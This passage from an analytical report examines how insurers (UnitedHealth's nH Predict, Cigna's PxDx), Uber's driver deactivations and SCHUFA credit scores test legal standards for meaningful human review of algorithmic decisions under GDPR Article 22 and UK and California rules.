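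One per cent of a 16.6-day prediction is about four hours. STAT's summary of its reporting, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls the one per cent figure an "overall target", which suggests that the company looked at averages rather than each stay. An average target allows one patient to stay longer if another leaves earlier, but it is still hard for a single case manager to meet.

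Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by 8 days. Chance alone will then typically move the average stay of a case manager's *n* patients about 8/√*n* days away from the average prediction. With 50 patients, that is 1.1 days, or nearly 7 per cent of a 16.6-day prediction. Reducing this chance difference to 1 per cent would take about 2,300 patients. The 8 days are only an assumption, but even 4 days would require about 580 patients.

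A case manager who followed each patient's needs would therefore often miss the target, even if the algorithm was unbiased. To meet it, they would have to offset long stays by shortening others. Across the company's many thousands of patients, random variation would largely cancel out, and an accurate algorithm would make the target easy to meet. The harm depends on whether managers applied the target to individual employees, as Lynch's account suggests they did.

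### UnitedHealth's position

UnitedHealth maintains that staff use the tool to suggest what care patients need and to help families and nursing homes plan for what comes next. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the tool's length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only". The company appears to have gone further in court, where the judge summarized its position as denying any use of nH Predict. Its lawyers may have meant only that nobody uses the tool to decide coverage, which would fit the company's public statements.

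STAT's reporting is consistent with some of this. A doctor may sign every denial, and the tool may officially be only a guide, while the staff who manage the stays still have to keep to its predictions. The dispute is about whether the doctor's decision changes the outcome.

Guidance from February 2024 does not resolve that dispute. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, said that algorithms can help predict patients' needs but cannot solely dictate coverage, according to the Becker's article *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the guidance restricts decisions made solely by an algorithm, and an insurer can point to a doctor's signature on every denial as evidence that the algorithm did not decide alone.

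### The Senate inquiry and the Inspector General

The strongest official evidence concerns a different decision, whether to admit patients to post-acute care. Insurers usually require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve this care before it begins. The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

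UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that denials accelerated once naviHealth began managing post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. CMS collected only the overall figures, so it could not have seen the increase in post-acute denials.

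The timing makes naviHealth's involvement a plausible cause, but other things changed too, so the effect of nH Predict can't be isolated from the timing alone. In early 2021, for example, UnitedHealthcare tested another model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. Minutes of an internal committee recorded faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, some of them may have been correct. The subcommittee's staff found the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion caused them.

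The Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) published newer figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities among the 19 insurers reviewed. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. The Inspector General questioned whether insurers were giving contractors enough training and oversight. These findings concern naviHealth as a contractor and do not show what its algorithm contributed. They also do not test STAT's report about the 1 per cent target, because that target applied to patients already in a nursing home.

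### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* are patients whose post-acute care UnitedHealth stopped covering, and the estates and a family trust of other such patients. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. They want to represent a nationwide class of members. According to the complaint, some spent up to $70,000 of their own money on further care.

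People who dispute a Medicare denial must normally finish the official appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so no patient ever received the final decision needed to sue. A judge must assume at this stage of a case that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did any of this.

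The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota still dismissed five of the seven claims, because federal Medicare law already governs how insurers make coverage decisions and displaces state law on the same subject. One of the dismissed claims, for insurance bad faith, would have required the court to decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because of one sentence in the plan documents. In it, UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and did not mention artificial intelligence. To decide these claims, the court only has to compare what UnitedHealth promised with what it did.

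The case offers only a narrow kind of accountability. It can establish who really made the decisions, but the court has ruled out judging under state law whether relying on the algorithm was reasonable. Another insurer might avoid a similar claim by mentioning algorithms in its documents, although Medicare's rules would still require it to consider the individual patient.

UnitedHealth has tried to narrow the case further. In March 2025 its lawyer asked for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of the ruling (Pappas, 2025). The company later proposed starting with evidence on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, before turning to broader evidence. The court refused on 8 September 2025, expecting the split to cause delay and further disputes (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

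An order of 9 March 2026 gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, lists what UnitedHealth must produce:

- its policies for post-acute care claims since January 2017, and all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict
- performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors
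- documents about its internal AI review board, and the names of the board's members
- the names of the medical directors and coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

The evaluations and pay records may matter most, because STAT's reporting about penalties mainly concerns case managers, while UnitedHealth's defence depends on the medical directors. If the company also evaluated or paid medical directors according to how closely stays matched the predictions, it would be harder to argue that they decided independently. If it did not, the defence would be stronger, though doctors can defer to a prediction even when they face no penalty for departing from it.

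The judge refused to order UnitedHealth to hand over the algorithm's source code, the medical guidelines behind it and all employee disciplinary records. The contract claims can succeed without the code, because they depend on who made the decisions. But the plaintiffs will find it harder to show how the tool calculated a particular number of days.

UnitedHealth got an extension until 29 April 2026, according to Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The plaintiffs did not object, provided they got 45 more days for the expert statements, due on 15 May, that they need to seek class certification. At that point, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts.

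Humana, which has also used naviHealth, faces a separate lawsuit over nH Predict. In August 2025 a judge dismissed some claims but let others continue, including breach of contract and fraud.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The insurer Cigna used a different system, PxDx, which checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for the procedure. Claims that did not match went to a doctor for denial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

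Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software that speeds up payment to doctors, and that the review does not prevent care because it happens after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill.

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors had authority but neither the time nor the information to use it. Doctors who had not opened a patient's file had no basis for disagreeing, so nobody needed to threaten them. The naviHealth case managers reportedly knew enough to argue that patients needed longer stays, but risked their jobs if the stays ran over. Giving Cigna's doctors ten minutes per claim might have changed some outcomes, but more time would have done little for case managers who had to meet a 1 per cent target.

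Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They argue, much like the *Lokken* plaintiffs, that their plans promised them a doctor's decision and that signing denials in batches did not meet that promise. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, without deciding whether the denials had been lawful.

### Counting successful appeals

Patients in Medicare Advantage rarely appeal denials, but they usually win when they do. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. UnitedHealth had the highest rate among the large insurers, at 12.8 per cent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

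At these rates, 1,000 denials lead to about 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed and 22 fail. The other 885 denials stand because nobody appeals them. The *Lokken* plaintiffs cite a success rate of more than 90 per cent as evidence of the algorithm's "error rate", but successful appeals can't show how many of the 885 were wrong.

The table gives four possibilities. It assumes that every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial and that every failed appeal concerned a right one.

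| Assumption | Wrong among the 885 | Wrong among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No unappealed denial was wrong | 0 | 93 |
| 13% of all denials were wrong | 37 | 130 |
| Unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones | 714 | 807 |
| Every unappealed denial was wrong | 885 | 978 |

The 13 per cent comes from a 2022 Inspector General audit described in the Senate subcommittee's report. Auditors examined a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same rate held in 2024, about 4 per cent of unappealed denials would have been wrong, compared with 81 per cent of appealed ones. The 4 per cent is only illustrative, because the years differ and the auditors may have applied a different standard from the one insurers use on appeal.

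A gap is likely because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have strong evidence, and patients who know they don't qualify may not bother. KFF also points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary paperwork. The first reviewer may then have been right to refuse it on the evidence available, even though the patient needed the care.

But some people with strong cases never appeal, perhaps because they are too ill, have nobody to help them or cannot risk paying for care while they wait. Low appeal rates are therefore not evidence that patients accepted the decisions. The Senate documents show that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. They do not show that the company used such predictions to choose whom to deny.

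The success rate of appeals also varies with the type of care. For skilled nursing facilities, patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of denials in the Inspector General's review, and insurers overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials, including 97 per cent of those issued by naviHealth. For long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for extended periods, insurers overturned only 36 per cent of appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

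A success rate of 97 per cent is cause for serious concern, even though it is not an error rate. Either the first reviewers often got it wrong, or they often decided without documents that a phone call might have produced. The insurer could fix both problems before the patient had to appeal. The HHS OIG recommended that CMS address whatever was going wrong in the first reviews, but CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

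### What an appeal can change for a nursing home patient

When an insurer refuses to cover admission to a nursing home, it decides the first appeal itself. When it stops paying for somebody who is already there, the patient appeals to an independent organisation that reviews such decisions for Medicare and is not subject to the insurer's targets. During the appeal, however, the patient may have to leave or pay for each further day. Judge Tunheim considered this a harm that later payment might not repair, since some patients who went without care allegedly got worse or died.

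There is little public information on how often these appeals succeed, or how long coverage lasts after a patient wins. In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for records on post-acute care. In the letter to Humana, which Blumenthal's office published with *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they requested the number of notices ending nursing home coverage and the share of appeals against those notices that succeeded. They also asked how many patients who won then received another notice, and how soon. The answers would help test the *Lokken* plaintiffs' allegation that patients won appeals only to receive new denials.

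A patient in Walter's position can use therapy notes to dispute the claim that she has recovered, but the prediction is harder to challenge. Optum says it shares the tool's output with nursing homes and caregivers, so a family may be able to learn the expected discharge date. To check whether 16.6 days was a reasonable estimate, they would also need to know which past patients the algorithm had compared her with and how long those patients had stayed. If she wins the dispute without this information, the insurer has to resume payment, but the prediction and the targets of the staff managing her stay don't change.

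## Uber's driver deactivations and the test for real human involvement

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth's doctors really make the decisions they sign, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question about Uber. The company said its staff investigated every case before closing a driver's account for fraud. The court found no proof that their work was much more than symbolic. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations, in which it found no human involvement.

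Both cases concern Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. They reached Dutch institutions because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Uber both supplied and deployed the software, so it couldn't claim that another company had kept it from understanding how the software worked.

### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. When it suspected fraud, the process ran as follows:

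1. The software picked up a possible sign of fraud, such as an unnecessary detour that raised the fare, or a driver accepting trips without intending to complete them.
2. Uber temporarily blocked the account, and the driver could not take passengers.
3. According to Uber, at least one member of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated the signal manually.
4. If Uber concluded that the driver had committed fraud, it deactivated the account permanently.
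5. The driver received a notice saying that they had broken Uber's terms by committing fraud.

The examples of fraud signals come from Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report on the fine. The later steps come from WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal judgment. According to that summary, Uber also had no personal contact with the drivers in that case and never heard their side.

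Uber's software also deactivated drivers temporarily or permanently because of low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case. Drivers whose ratings stayed low were deactivated permanently, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (2026). Passengers therefore helped to decide who could keep working, without having to justify their ratings to anyone.

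The court and the regulator examined different parts of this process.

| Decision | Uber's account | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block for suspected fraud | Usually brief | No human involvement (regulator, 2026) |
| Permanent deactivation for fraud | The Kraków team investigated each case | No proof that the review was much more than symbolic (court, 2023) |
| Temporary deactivation for low ratings | Ended years ago | No human involvement (regulator, 2026) |
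| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Never automated | No human involvement (regulator, 2026) |

Review matters especially for fraud signals because most drivers are honest. If 1,000 out of 100,000 drivers commit fraud, and the software flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of the honest drivers, it will flag 900 fraudsters and 990 honest drivers. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly accurate system can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. A careful risk team could save the 990 from permanent deactivation, but they would still have lost income during the temporary block.

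### The judgment of 4 April 2023

Uber's drivers at first lost their challenge to the deactivations. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on two cases against Uber and one against Ola, which runs a similar app. The court accepted that people had taken part in Uber's permanent deactivations, which put those decisions outside Article 22. In the Ola case, it ordered the company to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

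On appeal, Uber again relied on the risk team, saying that staff in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the warning and temporary block, and then based the final decision on that conversation.

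A conversation can give the reviewer information that the software lacks. A driver accused of taking a detour may know that the road was closed or that the passenger had asked to stop somewhere. Staff who look only at the trip data behind the signal have little reason to disagree with the signal. The calls probably also gave Allegheny County's hotline staff information that the software lacked.

A company could prove real involvement in other ways. Had the team cleared a third of the blocked drivers after studying the route data, that would have been good evidence even without a phone call. Records of what staff opened, how long they spent on it and why they agreed or disagreed would also help.

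The court found that Uber had not proved enough human involvement by its Kraków team, not that the team had done nothing. Who has to prove this matters because drivers cannot observe what happens in an office in another country. They would almost always lose if they had to prove that nobody had properly reviewed their case. If the company has to prove that someone did, it needs to keep records of its reviews, which its managers might also use to judge whether the reviewers are useful.

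Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU agency for living and working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. WageIndicator's summary is inconsistent on this point. It describes the court's criticism of the reviews but ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. That statement matches the District Court's view, but neither the summary's own reasoning nor Eurofound's account supports it.

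### What the drivers could find out

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data on which it had based the deactivations, or access to that data. The drivers had to receive enough to check whether the data was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. A driver accused of detours, for example, would need to know which trips were involved and what the data showed about them, not only that Uber alleged "fraud".

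Uber argued that its trade secrets justified withholding the information. Secrecy is easier to justify for a fraud detection system than for most systems, since drivers who knew exactly what triggered it could avoid detection. But a driver can check a disputed trip without knowing the threshold the software applies to everyone. According to WageIndicator, the court held that Uber had not sufficiently shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets.

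Eurofound reads this part of the ruling more broadly, as barring a company from using trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. The narrower reading is safer, because a court can reject a complete refusal to disclose without deciding whether a company may black out particular details.

The court decided two related cases on the same day, another against Uber and one against Ola. In that Uber case, drivers from the United Kingdom asked about the systems that matched them with passengers and set prices in advance, and about how Uber calculated their average ratings, according to WageIndicator's summary *April 2023*. Uber had deactivated six of these drivers after accusing them of fraud or other harmful activities. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) reports that the court largely granted the requests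 for information about the companies' algorithms. Metikoš considers the judgments very important for the right to an explanation.

The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The €584,000 equals 146 days of penalties at that daily rate. The money went to the drivers, and the Centre counts two people affected, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal.

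So the drivers had an enforceable right to an explanation, but it was less certain what an explanation could change. The order that WageIndicator reports did not reopen their accounts. A driver who found an error in the data could use it to argue for reinstatement, but by then more than two years had passed since the first ruling.

### The fine of August 2026

The regulator's case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped the drivers request data about the decisions that affected their work. CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which is the lead authority for Uber across the EU.

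The Dutch authority made its decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Neither the authority nor Uber had published the full text by the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The public therefore knows the reasoning mainly from official announcements and from Reuters, which reviewed the document.

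The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, according to Sterling's report and Ravia and Hammer's summary of the authority's announcement. Several news reports, including DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), give 2020 to 2022. The longer period is more likely to be right because Ravia and Hammer took it from the announcement itself.

CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in both kinds of deactivation for low ratings. It says the decisions were significant enough for Article 22 to apply because drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money through Uber.

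By this reasoning, a temporary block is a decision in its own right. Uber could have broken the law even with an excellent risk team in Kraków, because the software stopped the driver from working before anyone looked at the case. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, made the same point when she said a human should have looked at these decisions first.

Uber has a serious argument that blocking a driver for a few hours may do less harm than letting fraud continue while a case waits for a reviewer. Sterling reports Uber's claim that most of the suspensions were brief. But the public accounts of the decision give no figures for their length, and a two-week block affects a driver very differently from a one-hour block. Article 22 also has exceptions, for example where a contract makes the automated decision necessary. Since the authority found a violation, it must have concluded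 that Uber did not satisfy them.

The second violation, over information, makes the first one worse, because drivers who do not know that software blocked them have no reason to ask for a person to review the decision. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had the right to ask for human intervention, according to the authority's research, described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

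### Uber's reply and its appeal

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says the Dutch authority examined old practices. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company stopped its temporary fraud blocks in 2021 and its ratings-based deactivations in 2022. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

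The authority says that software alone sometimes decided to permanently deactivate drivers for low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. DutchNews paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" does so, which would suggest that it once did. This wording is weak evidence of an admission because Reuters reports the denial more explicitly.

Uber also says that few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that count covers only one year and one kind of decision. It leaves out drivers the software blocked temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and the authority has not published a total. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but this overstates the amount per affected driver.

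The fine depends on Uber's size as well as on the harm. The GDPR limits such fines to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, according to figures in PPC Land, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The fine was 46 per cent of the maximum. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

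*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, confirmed on 4 November that Uber has appealed, but reported no outcome. Uber could win a reduction even if the main finding stands. The same French complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data to the United States, and Uber is contesting those too. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

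The regulator questioned Uber, judged its conduct and imposed consequences, but this accountability did not give drivers an effective appeal. A driver who lost work in 2018 had to wait eight years for the judgement, and the fine provides no compensation. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

### What makes human involvement real

The GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

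The Amsterdam judgment adds a demand for evidence, and the fine adds a point about timing. Taken together, they suggest four questions to ask about any review:

- Did it take place before the decision began to affect the person?
- Could the reviewer change the outcome?
- Did the reviewer know enough to have a reason for changing it?
- Can the organisation show that reviewers really did this work?

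The order of the questions matters for Uber because the temporary blocks failed on the first, so the others never arose. The permanent deactivations for fraud failed on the last question, since Uber could describe its reviews but not prove that they made a difference.

This test comes much closer to checking for operational control than a rule that requires only a person's signature. Cigna's doctors had authority but would fail the third question, because they reportedly signed denials without opening patients' files. The case managers at naviHealth are harder to classify, because they reportedly risked their jobs if they departed from the prediction. A court applying the European guidelines would have to decide whether people have the "authority" to change an outcome when doing so puts their jobs at risk.

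In March 2025, before it fined Uber, the Dutch authority tried to make the standard more concrete by consulting the public on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it. The second requirement is more demanding because it covers what reviewers do as well as what they are allowed to do. An organisation whose staff are afraid to overrule the system would have trouble meeting it.

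An override rate alone cannot show whether reviewers met this requirement. An independent check of a sample of cases would have produced much stronger evidence than Uber offered, though the Amsterdam judgment did not require one.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about somebody. The Act does not list what the reviewer must know or do, but it lets the government add detail through regulations.

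It also gives organisations more freedom to make decisions without a human reviewer. Mills & Reeve explain that a UK organisation can now base an automated decision on its "legitimate interests", a broad ground that covers many ordinary business purposes. It must have safeguards, including telling people about the decision and letting them contest it, with human review available. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data.

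Uber's old process might still have been unlawful under these rules, as the firm points out. The Dutch authority found that drivers had not received enough information, and providing information is one of the UK safeguards. But an automatic block followed by a clear notice and a prompt human review on request would be much easier to defend in the UK than in the EU.

The firm's general advice is to keep a human available for people who feel automation has treated them unfairly. This fits UK law better than it fits the Dutch decision. In the EU, an organisation that cannot rely on one of the exceptions needs meaningful human involvement in the decision itself, and offering to review it afterwards is not a substitute.

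California has the most detailed rules on what reviewers must do. The state's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Significant decisions include suspending or dismissing workers, and the rules also cover independent contractors.

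Under the Californian definition, a person is involved only if they know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Not specified in the Act | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
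| Reviewer's power | Genuine authority to overrule the algorithm | Not specified in the Act | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Reviewer's practice | Considers all relevant data and overrules when warranted | Involvement must be "meaningful", taking account of profiling | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
| If the involvement falls short | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed with safeguards | Allowed, but the business must give notice and usually an opt-out |

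The Dutch column combines the joint European guidelines with the authority's 2025 draft.

The last row may matter more to the affected person than the differences in wording. A Dutch driver can argue that the company should never have let software make the decision. A British driver can usually demand only an explanation and a review. A Californian driver may be able to opt out in advance, but a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

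Companies in California also have a stronger incentive to claim human involvement than companies in the UK. A Californian business that meets the three conditions is exempt from all the rules on automated decisions, including the duty to give notice, so it has a reason to present a weak review as a real one. The people affected may never learn that there was anything to question. A UK company can admit that its software makes the decisions and still act lawfully if it provides the safeguards.

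California's conditions also leave a gap, because they mention neither time for review nor penalties for disagreeing. A reviewer who understands the output, reads the file and has written authority to disagree might satisfy the definition even if the employer dismisses people who disagree too often. Cigna's doctors would probably fail to meet the definition, but it is less clear that a reviewer working under naviHealth's 1 per cent target would fail.

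### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The Dutch authority already treats the existing right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so the change would be smaller than it sounds.

A more important change concerns the existing exception for contracts. When an organisation relies on it, critics can object that automation was not necessary because an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would weaken that objection by stating that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could make the decision.

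PPC Land suggests that the authority would have analysed Uber's case differently under the new text, which is plausible for the automation finding. Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers made it necessary to act on fraud and poor ratings, and the fact that it could have sent each case to Kraków first would no longer have counted against it. It would still have had to show that blocking the driver's account was necessary, which is easier to argue for serious fraud than for a low average rating.

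The finding about information would probably have been the same under the proposal, because organisations would still have to tell people about automated decisions. Drivers would also keep the right to have a person step in afterwards. The proposal would mainly move human review from before the decision to after it, and only for those who ask. For a driver whose income stops when an account closes, the speed of that review would matter as much as its quality.

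The change may never become law, because the Council's early draft appeared to drop it and talks with the European Parliament had not begun by late November 2026.

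## SCHUFA's credit score: when the score counts as the decision

Uber both built and used the software that blocked its drivers' accounts, so drivers knew which company owed them an explanation. A loan application in Germany often involves two companies. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, calculates a score for how likely the applicant is to repay, and a bank uses that score when it grants or refuses the loan. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

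If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may find that neither the bank nor SCHUFA can explain why. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision, and in 2025 it set out what an explanation must contain.

### A refusal nobody could explain

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, C-634/21, 2023) concerned a woman whom the court called OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

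SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. To challenge her score, OQ needed to know which characteristics SCHUFA had used to place her in a group. The lender could not have told her, because lenders generally receive only the score.

| What an applicant may need | SCHUFA | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons for the score | Knows them | Generally doesn't have them |
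| How much the score counted | May not know | Knows |
| Correction of wrong data | Can correct its records | Can't correct SCHUFA's records |
| A different decision on the loan | Can't grant it | Can grant it |

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. The lender was not a party to the case, and SCHUFA told the judges it had already erased the disputed score, so even if OQ had won completely, her loan application would not have been reopened.

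### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA's view was that it only supplied information, which would put its scores outside Article 22.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that a credit score could itself be a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, but Article 22 also requires a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, and the CJEU accepted this as enough.

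The ruling therefore covers an agency's score if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. In the Uber judgment, the question was whether the staff in Kraków did enough after the software's signal and before the account was closed. Here the court looked at an earlier stage, before the score reached the bank, when no person had assessed the applicant. A loan officer's later actions matter mainly as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score.

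The court also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be mere preparation, and the applicant would have no right to learn from SCHUFA how the automated assessment worked. She might have that right against the bank, but the bank generally couldn't give her the information. The court saw a further risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

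A weakness in this argument is that a weather forecaster does not decide to cancel a football match, even if the league cancels whenever the forecast is bad. Lawmakers could also have required agencies to explain their scores to lenders, without calling a score a decision. But the court had to apply the GDPR as written, and its reading gives the applicant a right against the only company that knows how the score was produced.

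The ruling had a more drastic effect than a right to an explanation would, because Article 22 prohibits the scoring it covers unless an exception applies. The only German law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden judges, but pointed out that without a valid law SCHUFA would be violating the prohibition.

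### Testing the rule on two lenders

Imagine two lenders that buy the same score, which runs from 100 to 999. Each receives applications from 1,000 people who score below 500. The first lender refuses everyone below 500 without checking anything else, so it refuses all 1,000. The second also examines payslips, rent and existing debts, and lends to 400 of them.

Under the ruling, the score is clearly a decision for people who apply to the first lender. It probably isn't one for people who apply to the second, which often lends despite a low score. Applicants refused by the second lender would have to ask that lender for an explanation. The lender's own assessment might still fall under Article 22 if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

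Now suppose the second lender refuses 950 of the 1,000, which looks like "almost all cases". People with low scores often also have low incomes or heavy debts, so the lender might have refused 900 of the same people without seeing their scores. The score would then have changed only 50 outcomes. Whether the lender draws strongly on the score depends on how many refusals would have been approvals without it, and the refusal rate doesn't measure that. A regulator could test this by having the lender decide a sample of old applications again with the scores removed.

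Even the first lender doesn't rely on the score for every applicant. Someone who scores 700 passes the cut-off, and if the lender then refuses them because their income is low, the refusal depends little on the score. SCHUFA's score can therefore count as the decision for one applicant but not for another at the same lender.

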